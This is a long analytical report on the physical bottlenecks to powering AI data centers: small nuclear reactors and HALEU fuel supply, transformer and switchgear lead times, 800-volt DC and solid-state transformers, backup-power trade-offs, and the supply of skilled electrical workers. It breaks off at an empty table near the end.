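Antares, a company founded in 2023, was the first to bring its reactor to criticality, on June 4. It had begun machining the reactor's graphite core less than five months earlier, according to *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026). Later that month, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Valar Atomics had also succeeded. Deployable Energy's reactor was the third, which met the goal of three, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Aalo Atomics' reactor became the fourth early on July 4.

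That is fast for an industry in which a single review can take years. But Antares, Valar and Aalo reached criticality at zero power, so their reactors produced almost no heat. John Wagner, who directs the laboratory that hosted Antares, wrote that this "is not electricity generation." A zero-power test confirms the physics of the core, but it doesn't show whether the cooling system can remove heat for years, the fuel and metal can survive the radiation, or the plant can run without frequent repairs.

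The program has therefore shortened the time from design to first test more than the time from first test to working power plant. Antares aims to deliver its first reactors to military and space customers in 2028. A company that wants to sell power to an ordinary data center will generally still need an NRC license, though the test results should help it get one.

### The fuel limit

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Most reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5%. Many new designs, including those from Oklo, TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos, need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to 5–20%. Richer fuel allows a smaller core that runs longer between refuelings.

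The United States has no commercial source of HALEU, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026). Since late 2023, Centrus has run one small group of centrifuges in Ohio under a government contract, which produces about 0.9 tonnes a year. In October 2026 it shipped the first centrifuge for a much larger plant, but it expects no new capacity until 2029. Russia was once the only commercial supplier, and losing that supply delayed TerraPower's Wyoming reactor.

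Oklo's plans show how tight the uranium supply is. Centrus has agreed to supply uranium for up to five of Oklo's Ohio reactors, with deliveries from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). Five reactors would produce 375 MW, less than a third of the capacity of the campus that Meta is counting on. The government has set aside about five tonnes of uranium for Oklo's first reactor, in Idaho. If each Ohio reactor needs as much, five would need about 25 tonnes, which would take Centrus 28 years to produce at its present rate. If the uranium arrives in 2029, Oklo will have very little time to turn it into fuel and start a reactor in 2030.

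Buyers can avoid this limit by choosing a design that runs on ordinary fuel, such as NuScale's or the one used at Darlington. These reactors still have to go through permitting and construction.

### Could small reactors matter in a takeoff?

In a takeoff that lasted through 2027, new nuclear supply would come almost entirely from Palisades and Crane, which total about 1.6 GW. If the takeoff lasted until the end of 2031, new supply would also include Duane Arnold, perhaps half of the planned upgrades, and the first few small reactors. The estimates below are for the end of 2030.

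| Route | Promised or targeted | Credible |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Output increases | 2.7 GW | 1–2 GW |
| Small reactors | About 0.5 GW | 0–0.3 GW |
| Total | 5.5 GW | 3.3–4.6 GW |

The target for output increases is the rest of the Energy Department's 5 GW goal. The small reactors are from Kairos, Oklo and TerraPower. The credible range assumes at least one will be late, since first units usually are.

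SemiAnalysis forecasts that the US will build 84 GW of data centers in 2030. At that rate, four years of nuclear additions would supply two to three weeks of construction, even if data centers got all of the power. Small reactors therefore almost certainly won't matter in the first three years of a takeoff, and very likely won't matter in the first five. They could matter to a particular campus, or in the 2030s if demand is still growing.

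To get even 5 GW from small reactors by the end of 2031, companies would have to finish 67 units the size of Oklo's. Buyers would have to order dozens of reactors and pay for the factories before the first reactor had run for a year. The NRC would have to license reactors in months, relying heavily on the pilot tests.

The government would also have to release fuel, most likely by diluting uranium from its weapons stockpile. One tonne of weapons-grade uranium makes nearly five tonnes of HALEU, so fueling a gigawatt of Oklo's reactors would take about 14 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. The United States has far more than that but reserves most of it for weapons and the Navy's reactors. The first reactors would also have to work almost as designed, because a fault that appeared after a year of operation could affect every reactor already on the production line.

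## Obtaining transformers and switchgear

A data center campus needs transformers and breakers whether it runs on gas, solar or nuclear power. A US buyer who joins the ordinary queue for a large transformer will probably wait two to four years, longer than the fastest builders need for a whole data center. Price matters much less than the wait, because a set of large transformers for a gigawatt costs about as much as an AI company could lose from one or two days of delay.

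### Building a large transformer

A transformer has two copper windings around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, which produces an alternating voltage in the second winding. The voltages are proportional to the number of turns, so 345,000 volts across 1,000 turns becomes 34,500 volts across 100 turns. Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). This rating is slightly higher than the megawatts delivered because some of the current does no useful work.

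The buyer of a large transformer specifies its voltages, power rating and permitted losses, and the route to the site may limit its size. Engineers then design a unit to meet these requirements. Factories build an average of only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). The department still used that figure in Pereira's 2026 presentation, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*.

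Workers build a transformer's core from thousands of steel strips, each about a quarter of a millimeter thick, and stack them so that the corner joints overlap. Poor joints waste energy and create hot spots. Other workers wind paper-covered copper around cylinders, guiding many of the turns by hand and fitting spacers that leave channels for oil. These two jobs and the final assembly need the most skill. Machines can wind small, identical coils quickly, but they help less when nearly every order is different.

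The core and windings then spend days in a vacuum oven, because damp insulation fails at high voltage. Welders have to finish the steel tank before the drying ends, because the windings start to reabsorb moisture once they leave the oven. Workers lower the assembly into the tank and fill it with oil, which insulates the windings and carries away heat. In a test bay, technicians measure the losses, run the unit until its temperature settles, and apply voltage surges that simulate lightning. If the unit fails, workers may have to open the tank and rewind a coil, while other finished units wait for the bay.

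The largest transformers weigh about 400 tons. Crews drain the oil and remove the radiators and bushings (the insulators that carry conductors through the tank wall) before loading the rest onto a special railcar. North America had only about 30 such cars in 2014. At the site, another crew spends weeks reassembling, refilling and retesting the unit.

In 2010, US factories delivered large transformers in five to 12 months on average. The manufacturing process has changed little since, so most of a two- or three-year wait today is spent waiting for materials and a place in the factory.

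### Breakers and switchgear

When a breaker opens, the current keeps flowing through an arc of hot gas between the contacts. A medium-voltage breaker separates its contacts inside a sealed vacuum bottle, where the arc goes out when the current next falls to zero. A high-voltage breaker blows an insulating gas across the arc, so it needs gas-tight chambers, a powerful mechanism and tall bushings.

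Workers make medium-voltage switchgear by bolting breakers and copper bars into steel cabinets, wiring the relays that detect faults, and testing the finished row. The cabinets are much the same from job to job, so a switchgear factory can expand faster than a transformer plant. But the wiring is often specific to the site, and a late change to the protection scheme can mean redoing it.

### Counting the equipment for one gigawatt

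Suppose a campus draws 1,000 MW, including cooling, or about 1,050 MVA. The table compares a campus on the grid with the two off-grid plants sized earlier, one with fourteen 100 MW turbines and the other with 261 engines.

| Equipment | Grid connection | Off-grid turbines | Off-grid engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up transformers, 120 MVA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Step-down transformers, 200 MVA | 7 | 7 | 0 |
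| High-voltage breakers | 14 | 32 | 0 |
| Hall transformers, 2.5 MVA | 530 | 530 | 530 |
| Medium-voltage breakers | 670 | 680 | 920 |

These rough counts assume one spare step-down transformer, two incoming grid lines, three high-voltage breakers for every two lines or transformers, and hall transformers loaded to 80%. Each hall transformer has its own breaker, and each group of eight has two supply breakers.

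Turbines let a campus get power without waiting for a grid connection, but they triple the number of large transformers it needs. A campus that uses engines can avoid large transformers if the engines stand in blocks beside the data halls and generate at medium voltage. But spare engines in one block can't easily supply another, so the campus may need more spares than calculated earlier. If the campus later connects to the grid, it will also need the equipment in the first column.

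The Department of Energy's 2014 report priced 300 to 500 MVA transformers for 345,000-volt lines at $2.5 million to $4 million each. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019. If the 2014 prices rose by the same percentage, each transformer would now cost $4.4 million to $7.1 million. The seven step-down units would then cost roughly $40 million to $65 million, if transport and installation add 25 to 30%. A delay that costs $15 billion a year costs about $41 million a day, so the seven units would cost about as much as 1 to 1.6 days of delay.

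The research firm Wood Mackenzie expects the largest data-center operators to need 9,395 pad-mounted transformers (the type that stands beside a hall) in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025, the American Public Power Association reported. At 530 per gigawatt, that is enough for about 18 GW, while SemiAnalysis forecasts 84 GW. The two firms count somewhat different things, but if SemiAnalysis is closer, manufacturers that plan around Wood Mackenzie's number will have much too little capacity.

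### Waiting times and prices

POWER reported that large transformers took 30 to 60 weeks to arrive before the pandemic. The most widely quoted figures since then come from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025.

| Equipment | Average wait, mid-2025 | Price change | Estimated US shortfall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128 weeks | +77% since 2019 | 30% |
| Step-up transformers for power plants | 144 weeks | +45% since 2019 | Over 700 units |
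| Distribution transformers | Shorter than for large units | Up to +95% since 2019 | 10% |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | +50% since 2021 (medium voltage) | Not given |

The wait for high-voltage breakers was about 151 weeks by late 2023, roughly double the old norm, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. That number may well be out of date.

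Estimates of lead times from 2026 disagree. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest, which suggests some easing. But pv magazine reported in May that the consulting firm PwC had found waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest. Part of the gap may be because Rystad covers several regions, and an average hides the longest waits. Like many articles, The Next Web's also presents the 128-week average as current, though that figure was already a year old.

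Wood Mackenzie put the wait for data-center electrical equipment as a whole at 18 to 36 months in April 2026, according to *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026). If that range includes switchgear, the wait for switchgear has grown since 2025, when it was 44 weeks. Waits for three-phase pad-mounted transformers were already rising in 2025, while waits for the pole-top transformers that serve homes had eased.

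*Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske) forecasts that the shortage of step-up transformers will shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030, partly because federal support for wind and solar is ending. That may be too optimistic, because if a third of the 75 GW of on-site generating equipment on order were turbines of 50 to 100 MW, those turbines alone would need 250 to 500 step-up transformers.

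### Steel, copper and the smaller parts

Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, an iron-silicon alloy that mills roll and heat until its crystals line up in the direction the core will be magnetized. A few companies in Japan, South Korea, China and Europe make most of it. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only producer in North America, according to *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* (Schwartz). *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon, 2026) argues that the United States needs a second supplier and better grades of steel.

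Steel has not always been the tightest limit, however. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reports that the price of steel had fallen 60 to 70% when large transformers still took close to three years to obtain. The price later rose by more than 20% within months. US tariffs apply to the steel itself, so transformer makers increasingly buy finished cores from Canada and Mexico. EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* puts core imports at over $40 million a month in 2025, up from $10 million in 2018.

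Some researchers worry more about copper. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, modeled how much equipment the United States could build with the metals likely to reach its manufacturers. If demand grew quickly, the country would be about 28.5% short of transformers, inverters and similar equipment by 2030. Copper would run short first, from 2027. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that the shortfall for transformers alone would be almost 15%, or about 25% if trade broke down. If demand grew modestly, there would be enough transformers.

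Yao and Dvorkin used metals as a stand-in for factory data, which manufacturers keep private. This probably exaggerates the problem for AI companies. By the study's figures, the transformers for a grid-connected gigawatt contain about 460 tons of copper. At that rate, 84 GW would need only 39,000 tons, or 2 to 3% of the copper the country uses in a year, and AI companies can outbid most other users. Boucher and colleagues describe a narrower shortage, in which too few suppliers make copper wire to the specifications that windings require.

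A transformer also needs dense insulating board, bushings and usually a tap changer. A tap changer is a switch that adds or removes winding turns to keep the voltage steady. Few firms make these parts, and the German company Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen dominates the tap changer market. Even in 2014, high-voltage bushings could take five months to arrive, and a nearly finished transformer can't be tested without them.

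### Imports and new factories

*Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reported that imports were on course to make up 80% of the US supply of large transformers in 2025 and half the supply of small ones. In 2010, US factories met about 15% of the country's demand for units above 60 MVA. Four new or expanded plants opened between 2010 and 2013, but the country still depends on imports for large transformers almost as much as it did in 2010.

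Manufacturers are now building again:

| Company and place | Product | Investment | Added capacity | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large transformers | $421 million | Its first US plant for these | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | $340 million | Not given | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large transformers | $457 million | Largest such plant in the US | 2028 |
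| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | 10–160 MVA | $528 million | Doubles its US output of these sizes | 2029 |
| Hitachi Energy, Varennes, Quebec | Large transformers | CA$270 million | Nearly triples the plant's output | Not given |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | Power transformers | Not given | 30% more US output | 2026 |
| Prolec GE, North Carolina and other sites | Medium-power and pad-mounted | Over $300 million | Not given | Not given |

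Most of these figures come from POWER and pv magazine. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) gives the Gallman plant's capacity, and *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) gives its cost and opening date. GE Vernova agreed in 2025 to take full control of Prolec GE. Penrod reported that Siemens Energy plans to raise its total transformer capacity 50% by 2030.

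Rystad expects factories to add nearly 200 GVA (200,000 MVA) of yearly capacity in 2026. By the counts above, 84 GW of grid-connected data centers would need about 230 GVA of transformers of all sizes, while 84 GW running on off-grid turbines would need about 370 GVA. So the industry is expanding on roughly the right scale. But utilities want the same transformers, and a new plant produces little until its workers have learned to wind the coils. Past booms and busts have also made manufacturers cautious about building more, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*.

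### Is the shortage partly self-made?

Patrick Tarver, who owns the brokerage Bolt Electrical, told POWER that "there is not a shortage." He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the first drawings, a period that excludes the initial engineering. He blames utilities' procurement practices, saying their vendor lists and layers of approval keep out factories with spare capacity. Tarver earns 12 to 15% on each sale, and POWER found his claim hard to check.

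Other evidence supports a milder version of this claim. Pereira counts more than 80,000 configurations of distribution transformer in the United States, far more than customers could need. Buyers also order more than they can use right away. Utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, and waits for new ones got shorter when they stopped, according to Schwartz. Some developers now pay for factory slots before they have chosen a site.

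The usual reply is that large transformers are too expensive and too customized to hoard. Makers' margins on power transformers have also quadrupled since 2020, which would be odd if buyers could easily turn to idle factories. But the two accounts can both be true if the factories that utilities trust have queues while some others have spare capacity. An AI company can follow Tarver's advice for the transformers it will own, but not for equipment that the utility will own and maintain.

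### Ways around the queue

A company planning several campuses can order dozens of identical transformers. It pays for the engineering once, workers get faster with repetition, and if one site is delayed, its transformers can go to another that is ready. Each transformer may cost a little more or waste more energy than a custom one, and a site whose grid voltage doesn't match can't use the design. The main danger is that a design flaw would appear in every unit.

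Paying early is probably the most valuable step. Schwartz describes customers who commit to a quantity years ahead, giving only the voltages and power ratings, and settle the other details 16 weeks before production starts. If a buyer guesses wrong, the transformer won't fit the site, but in this market someone else will usually take it. Even buying a spare unit outright costs only as much as the money lost in a few hours of delay.

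Refurbished transformers can arrive within months if a dealer has a suitable one. They usually cost less than new ones, though rewinding can cancel most of the saving. Old paper insulation is brittle, so a short circuit that a new unit would survive can destroy an old one. Buyers should test the oil for gases that reveal past overheating, and plan to replace the unit when a new one arrives.

Foreign makers offer the most additional capacity. Tariffs can add 20% or more to the price, but a buyer can easily accept that to get a transformer a year sooner. A utility can take several years to approve an unfamiliar factory, though a private buyer can move faster by sending its own inspectors to watch the tests. Shipping damage, a change in tariffs or a slow supply of spare parts could still cancel the benefit. Security restrictions and tax rules make Chinese factories a special case. Solid-state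 transformers, which change voltage with electronics, might eventually replace some conventional units inside data centers.

The most direct way to get equipment sooner is to outbid other buyers. Yury Dvorkin expects manufacturers to first serve whoever pays the highest premium, and a data-center company can pay far more than a small utility. This works for one campus, but if all AI companies did it during a takeoff, utilities would wait longer for the transformers they need to upgrade the grid, including some upgrades for those companies' own campuses.

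## Redesigning data-center power to need less equipment

A developer who can't get electrical equipment sooner can design a data center that needs less of it. Nvidia is promoting 800-volt direct current, which reduces the number of power conversions between the grid and the chips. Meta and Microsoft have left out backup equipment at some sites and accepted a higher risk of outages. Leaving out backup has probably saved more equipment so far than 800-volt direct current has.

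### Seven conversions

In a conventional data center, power takes this path:

substation → medium-voltage switchgear → hall transformer → uninterruptible power supply (UPS) → distribution unit → rack → chip

The hall transformer lowers the voltage to 415 or 480 volts. The UPS converts the alternating current to direct current, which keeps its batteries charged, and then converts it back. The distribution unit divides the power among the racks, where power supplies convert it to direct current at about 54 volts for the regulators beside each chip.

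Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026), in *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, a SemiAnalysis report, count seven conversion stages and estimate that 82% of the energy gets through. By their figures, the regulators are 92% efficient, the rack power supplies are 94% efficient, and the UPS loses about 3%. That leaves about 2% for transformers and wiring:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.92 ≈ 0.82

The regulators lose the most, and every 800-volt design still needs them.

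### Why higher voltage needs less copper

A 1 MW rack draws:

1,000,000 W ÷ 54 V ≈ 18,500 A

1,000,000 W ÷ 800 V = 1,250 A

Because heat loss grows with the square of the current, the same copper bars would lose about 1/220 as much energy at 800 volts. Engineers give up most of that saving to make the conductors thinner. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a 1 MW rack needs about 200 kg of copper bars at around 50 volts. If the copper shrank in proportion to the current, 14 kg would be enough at 800 volts. A thousand such racks would save about 186 tonnes of copper, less than half the amount in the transformers for a grid-connected gigawatt. The wiring between the UPS and the racks already runs at 415 volts or more, so the copper saving there is smaller, which Nvidia estimates at 45%.

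Nobody builds 1 MW racks yet. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin racks draw 180 to 220 kW, which 54-volt equipment can supply. Nvidia wants denser racks because chips exchange data about eight times faster within a rack than between racks. But in *800 VDC Architecture*, Nvidia engineers Huntington and Tu expect liquid-cooled 54-volt equipment to support up to 570 kW per rack.

Nvidia's Kyber rack, at about 600 kW, is the first that would need 800 volts. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported SemiAnalysis's finding that problems with a large circuit board had delayed the rack. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reported that Nvidia denied any change to its plans.

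### What is shipping, and what it removes

The efficiencies below are SemiAnalysis estimates, and the dates combine its forecasts with Nvidia's.

| Design | Equipment removed | Share of energy reaching the chips | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 82.0% | In use |
| 800-volt power rack | None | 83.7% | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power rack without a central UPS | UPS | 86.5% | 2027–2028 |
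| Central 800-volt rectifier | Also 480-volt switchgear and distribution units | 86.9% | Single rows from late 2027, whole halls from late 2028 |
| Solid-state transformer | Also hall transformers and separate rectifiers | 87.4% | At scale from 2029 |

The power rack stands beside the computing racks and converts ordinary alternating current to 800 volts. It lets owners use 800-volt racks in existing buildings, but it adds about $500,000 per megawatt and doesn't eliminate any upstream equipment. This first 800-volt product therefore makes the equipment shortage slightly worse.

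Removing the central UPS provides more than half of the total efficiency gain and doesn't require 800 volts. Google and Meta did this years ago in alternating-current data centers by putting small batteries in the racks.

Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026) reports a much larger gain, which the research firm Enverus modeled. But if the regulators alone lose 8%, no design can deliver more than 92% of the power to the chips, so Enverus must have assumed more efficient regulators or left them out.

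The Chinese company Envision says it has completed the first commercial data-center deployment of an integrated 800-volt system, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. It had been testing the system since August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* reports that the campus's first phase is 120 MW. The new system may serve only part of that phase.

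Citi's *The Next Power Shift* forecasts that 800-volt designs will account for 16% of new data-center capacity worldwide in 2027 and 58% in 2028. The forecast depends on shipments of high-end servers, so if Kyber is delayed, the jump would probably come later.

### How a solid-state transformer works

An ordinary transformer needs a heavy core because grid current alternates only 60 times a second. The voltage a winding can handle depends on four things:

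voltage ∝ frequency × turns × core area × magnetic field

A transformer's core material limits the magnetic field, but a higher frequency allows a smaller core and fewer turns. A solid-state transformer (SST) raises the frequency with semiconductor switches. It converts medium-voltage alternating current to direct current, then back to alternating current at 20,000 cycles a second or more. A small transformer lowers the voltage, and a final stage converts the output to 800 volts of direct current.

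The core of a solid-state transformer (SST) is about 90% smaller than a conventional transformer's. The chipmaker Infineon claims that the complete SST can be 14 times smaller and 40 times lighter. The efficiency advantage is much less clear. A 400 kW prototype at the Swiss university ETH Zurich reached 98% efficiency, but researchers there found that an ordinary transformer with a modern rectifier can do as well.

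Bontigui and colleagues estimate that, per megawatt, an SST costs $1.0 million to $1.5 million and replaces about $750,000 of conventional equipment. For a gigawatt, the extra cost is $250 million to $750 million. A delay of six to 18 days would cost the same at the $41 million a day used earlier.

A gigawatt of IT power needs about 530 hall transformers of 2.5 MVA. About 210 solid-state transformers of 4.8 MW could replace them. *DG Matrix and Satterfield & Pontikes Join Forces* (Joshi, 2026) reports that transformer shortages have delayed projects by up to nine months.

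### Who makes them and where they run

| Maker | Unit size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DG Matrix | 3.2–4.8 MW | Shipping units before certification in May 2026 |
| Amperesand | 3.2–4.8 MW | Aimed to deploy 30 MW in 2026 |
| Heron Power | 4.2 MW | Building a 40 GW factory in the US |
| China XD Electric | 2.4 MW | In Chinese data centers, according to trade press |
| Sungrow | 3 MW | Launched in July 2026 |
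| Envision | 2.5 MW | Launched |
| Enphase | Not given | Pilots planned for 2027, volume shipments for 2028 |

The table draws on Bontigui and colleagues, pv magazine's *Sungrow launches 3 MW solid-state transformer* (2026), TaiyangNews' *Envision Showcases Dispatchable Clean-Power Solutions At Intersolar*, and Electronic Design's *Scalable IQ GaN-Based Solid-State Transformer Architecture Eyes AI Data Centers* (2026).

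Deployments of solid-state transformers (SSTs) are still small. The University of California, San Diego, is preparing a demonstration with a state grant of about $8.5 million, according to the California Energy Commission (2026). The longest-running SST has been on the Swiss railways since 2011, so none has yet run for the 30 to 40 years that ordinary transformers last. No maker has published reliability data from a large data center.

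The first SSTs from DG Matrix and Amperesand won't save any transformers, because they accept 415 or 480 volts and so still need the hall transformer. Most SSTs that accept medium voltage are built for about 15,000 volts, but many large AI campuses distribute power at 34,500 volts. Those campuses would need either another transformer in between or a new generation of SSTs, which Nvidia expects toward 2029.

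BCCCI reports that the Chinese manufacturer TGOOD claims to deliver its prefabricated substation, which includes SSTs, in five months instead of 12 to 18. But the substation also contains conventional high-voltage transformers, so most of the time saved presumably comes from assembling it in a factory.

### The new bottlenecks

An SST's input stage usually needs silicon-carbide switches that can withstand 3,300 volts or more, and manufacturers still make these in limited numbers. Enphase is trying to avoid the shortage by using many lower-voltage switches. Infineon will supply it with 900-volt gallium-nitride switches, according to Electronic Design's *900-V Bidirectional GaN Powers Solid-State Transformers Key to AI* (2026).

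Direct-current breakers are another bottleneck. A mechanical breaker can take about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault, while a solid-state breaker can do it in under 1 millisecond but costs more, and few models are certified. Nvidia plans to start with mechanical breakers on 125-ampere branches, which carry 100 kW each. A 1 MW rack would need a 1,250-ampere breaker, and Nvidia is still developing a solid-state one.

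Safety rules may take longest. The National Electrical Code, which nearly every US state adopts, should get its first substantial provisions for 800-volt data centers in 2029. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect complete rules until 2032 or 2035. Until then, builders have to persuade local inspectors to approve each site, which is easier for Google than for a small developer. As of May 2026, no solid-state transformer had the safety certification that US data centers normally require. Engineers also haven't agreed on how to ground these systems.

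Technicians can swap a 48-volt server tray with little protection, but many of the same jobs at 800 volts will require insulated gloves, a face shield and special training. Cooling equipment still runs mostly on alternating current, so the building needs both alternating-current and direct-current systems.

Solid-state transformers (SSTs) could also make a grid connection harder to get, because their software determines how the campus responds when grid voltage dips, and planners' existing models don't cover this. The Texas grid operator already requires detailed simulations from all large users.

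### Leaving out the backup

Companies can use less equipment right away by accepting less uptime. Meta does this at many sites, where it aims for only 99% uptime. Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio has no backup generators.

Microsoft has set a much higher availability target with almost as little equipment. In November 2025 it said its Fairwater site in Atlanta could achieve 99.99% availability without on-site generation or a UPS for its AI chips. It chose the site partly for its reliable grid power. The target is plausible but at the top of the range for a good substation connection, and few other sites could match it. Bontigui and colleagues say Microsoft's newer designs have generators for part of the load.

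A site without a UPS also has to get through brief dips in voltage. Each of Nvidia's new power supplies stores 1,200 joules, enough to run at its full 18.3 kW for about 66 milliseconds. Line faults often clear in 50 to 100 milliseconds, so this would cover only the shorter ones. Optional batteries in the power rack can supply power for 60 seconds.

A campus without generators also gives up an easy way to reduce its grid use at peak times. If it has a flexible connection and no large batteries, it has to pause computing instead.

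### What each choice saves, and what an outage costs

These estimates are for 1 GW of IT power, with generators sized to run the cooling too.

| Choice | Equipment avoided | Change in cost | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup generators | About 400 diesel units of 3 MW | −$1.2 billion | 0–6 months |
| No central UPS | 1 GW of converters and batteries | −$1.2 billion | 0–6 months |
| Central 800-volt rectifiers | 480-volt switchgear and distribution units | Small | 0–3 months, from about 2028 |
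| SSTs on medium voltage | 530 hall transformers | +$0.25–0.75 billion | 0–9 months, from about 2029 |

The times are rough guesses, since companies publish little about them. Leaving out a piece of equipment saves time only if it would have arrived last. If a hall takes 12 months to build and its generators take 18, skipping the generators saves six months, unless the UPS also takes 18 months. So the savings from leaving out different pieces of equipment can't simply be added together.

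The table below shows the revenue a gigawatt would lose to outages each year.

| Availability | Time without power | Loss at $25 billion a year | Loss at $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | $250 million | $1 billion |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | $25 million | $100 million |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | $2.5 million | $10 million |

Generators and a UPS together cost about $2.4 billion, or $260 million a year over 15 years at 7% interest. At the lower revenue, raising availability from 99% to 99.99% saves about $248 million a year, slightly less than they cost. If the grid already provides 99.9%, they recover less than a tenth of their cost. At the higher revenue, backup is clearly worthwhile if the grid provides 99%, but still not if it provides 99.9%. Ontiveros and colleagues think generators add only about one nine of availability in practice, because human error and slow recovery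 cause most downtime.

Frequent short outages cost more than the table shows, because a training run loses the work since its last saved copy and takes time to restart. If each interruption wastes an extra hour, 20 one-minute outages cost about $58 million at the lower revenue. Small rack batteries could prevent most of that loss.

Speed matters more than any of these costs. At $25 billion a year, the outages in a year at 99% availability cost about as much as opening six days late. A company that would otherwise wait even a month for backup equipment should open without it and add it later if customers need it.

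### The equipment that remains

None of these designs generates electricity or brings it to the site. With SSTs, a gigawatt of IT equipment would draw about 1,050 MW before cooling, 6% less than the 1,120 MW in a conventional design. SemiAnalysis expects about 39 GW of added 800-volt capacity by 2030. Most of it will use power racks, which save at most 58 MW per gigawatt, so the total saving would be about 2.3 GW.

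If the whole campus in the previous section used 6% less power, it would need only six large step-down transformers instead of seven, and 12 high-voltage breakers instead of 14. It would still wait years for this equipment if it joined the ordinary queue. If it ran off the grid, it would still need all 14 of its 100 MW turbines.

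## Finding enough electricians and other skilled workers

A gigawatt campus needs thousands of people to install and test its transformers, breakers and generators. Electricians are the largest group and account for 30 to 40% of the hours worked on a data-center site. Training an electrician takes four or five years, so construction during a takeoff that lasted a year or two would rely mostly on people who already know the work and on apprentices working beside them.

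### The trades and their numbers

| Trade | Main task on an AI campus | US jobs | Median pay | Openings a year | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | Cable, switchgear and controls | 821,000 | $63,190 | 72,700 | 4–5 years |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | Cooling, gas and steam pipes | 504,500 | $62,970 | 44,000 | 4–5 years |
| Line workers | Power lines to the site | 127,400 | $92,560 | 10,700 | 3–4 years |
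| Millwrights | Placing and aligning turbines, engines and pumps | 41,300 | $65,170 | Not given | 3–4 years |
| Substation and relay technicians | Testing transformers, breakers and protective relays | 20,720 | $103,000 | 2,000 | Not given |
| Boilermakers | Steam boilers in gas plants | 10,200 | $73,340 | 800 | About 4 years |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, updated in November 2026. The next three rows use the agency's 2024 figures from *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* and *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*. Wagedex's *Electrical and Electronics Repairers, Powerhouse, Substation, and Relay* repackages federal data on relay technicians, and the boilermakers' pay and openings come from another Bureau of Labor Statistics profile.

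Federal statistics don't separately count pipe welders, protection engineers, or commissioning engineers. A campus needs both kinds of engineer before it can open. Protection engineers choose the relay settings so that a short circuit trips the nearest breaker instead of shutting down the whole site. Commissioning engineers start up each system and then simulate failures with everything running.

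The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the country to gain about 7,600 electricians a year through 2035. It also expects about 65,000 openings a year to replace electricians who retire, leave the workforce or change occupation, so about nine in ten openings don't add to the workforce.

### Workers for a one-gigawatt campus

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that the mechanical and electrical work in a 50 MW AI hall takes about 600,000 hours on site, or 12,000 per megawatt, with about 300 workers at the peak. To finish in nine months, 300 workers would have to average 51 hours a week, so the estimate seems to assume overtime. A gigawatt campus that built 20 such halls at once would need 12 million hours and 6,000 workers.

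The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, suggests that this is about right. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a workforce of over 5,000 for the 1.2 GW campus. Bontigui and colleagues put the peak at over 9,000, or 7.5 per megawatt, which would include the crews who prepared the ground and constructed the buildings.

A large power plant needs far fewer people to build. Holbrook and colleagues cite two combined-cycle plants. The workforce peaked at 283 for Palomar, a 546 MW plant in California, and at close to 1,000 for Guernsey, a 1,875 MW plant in Ohio. Both peaks work out to about half a worker per megawatt, or about 530 workers per gigawatt.

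Holbrook and colleagues also write that the power plant can account for a fifth to a quarter of the peak headcount on a gigawatt campus. The numbers above imply only about a tenth. The higher share fits a campus where factories do most of the mechanical and electrical work, which could leave about 2,250 workers in the halls.

### How the power source changes the crew

| Power source | Trades it relies on most | Main difficulty |
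|---|---|---|
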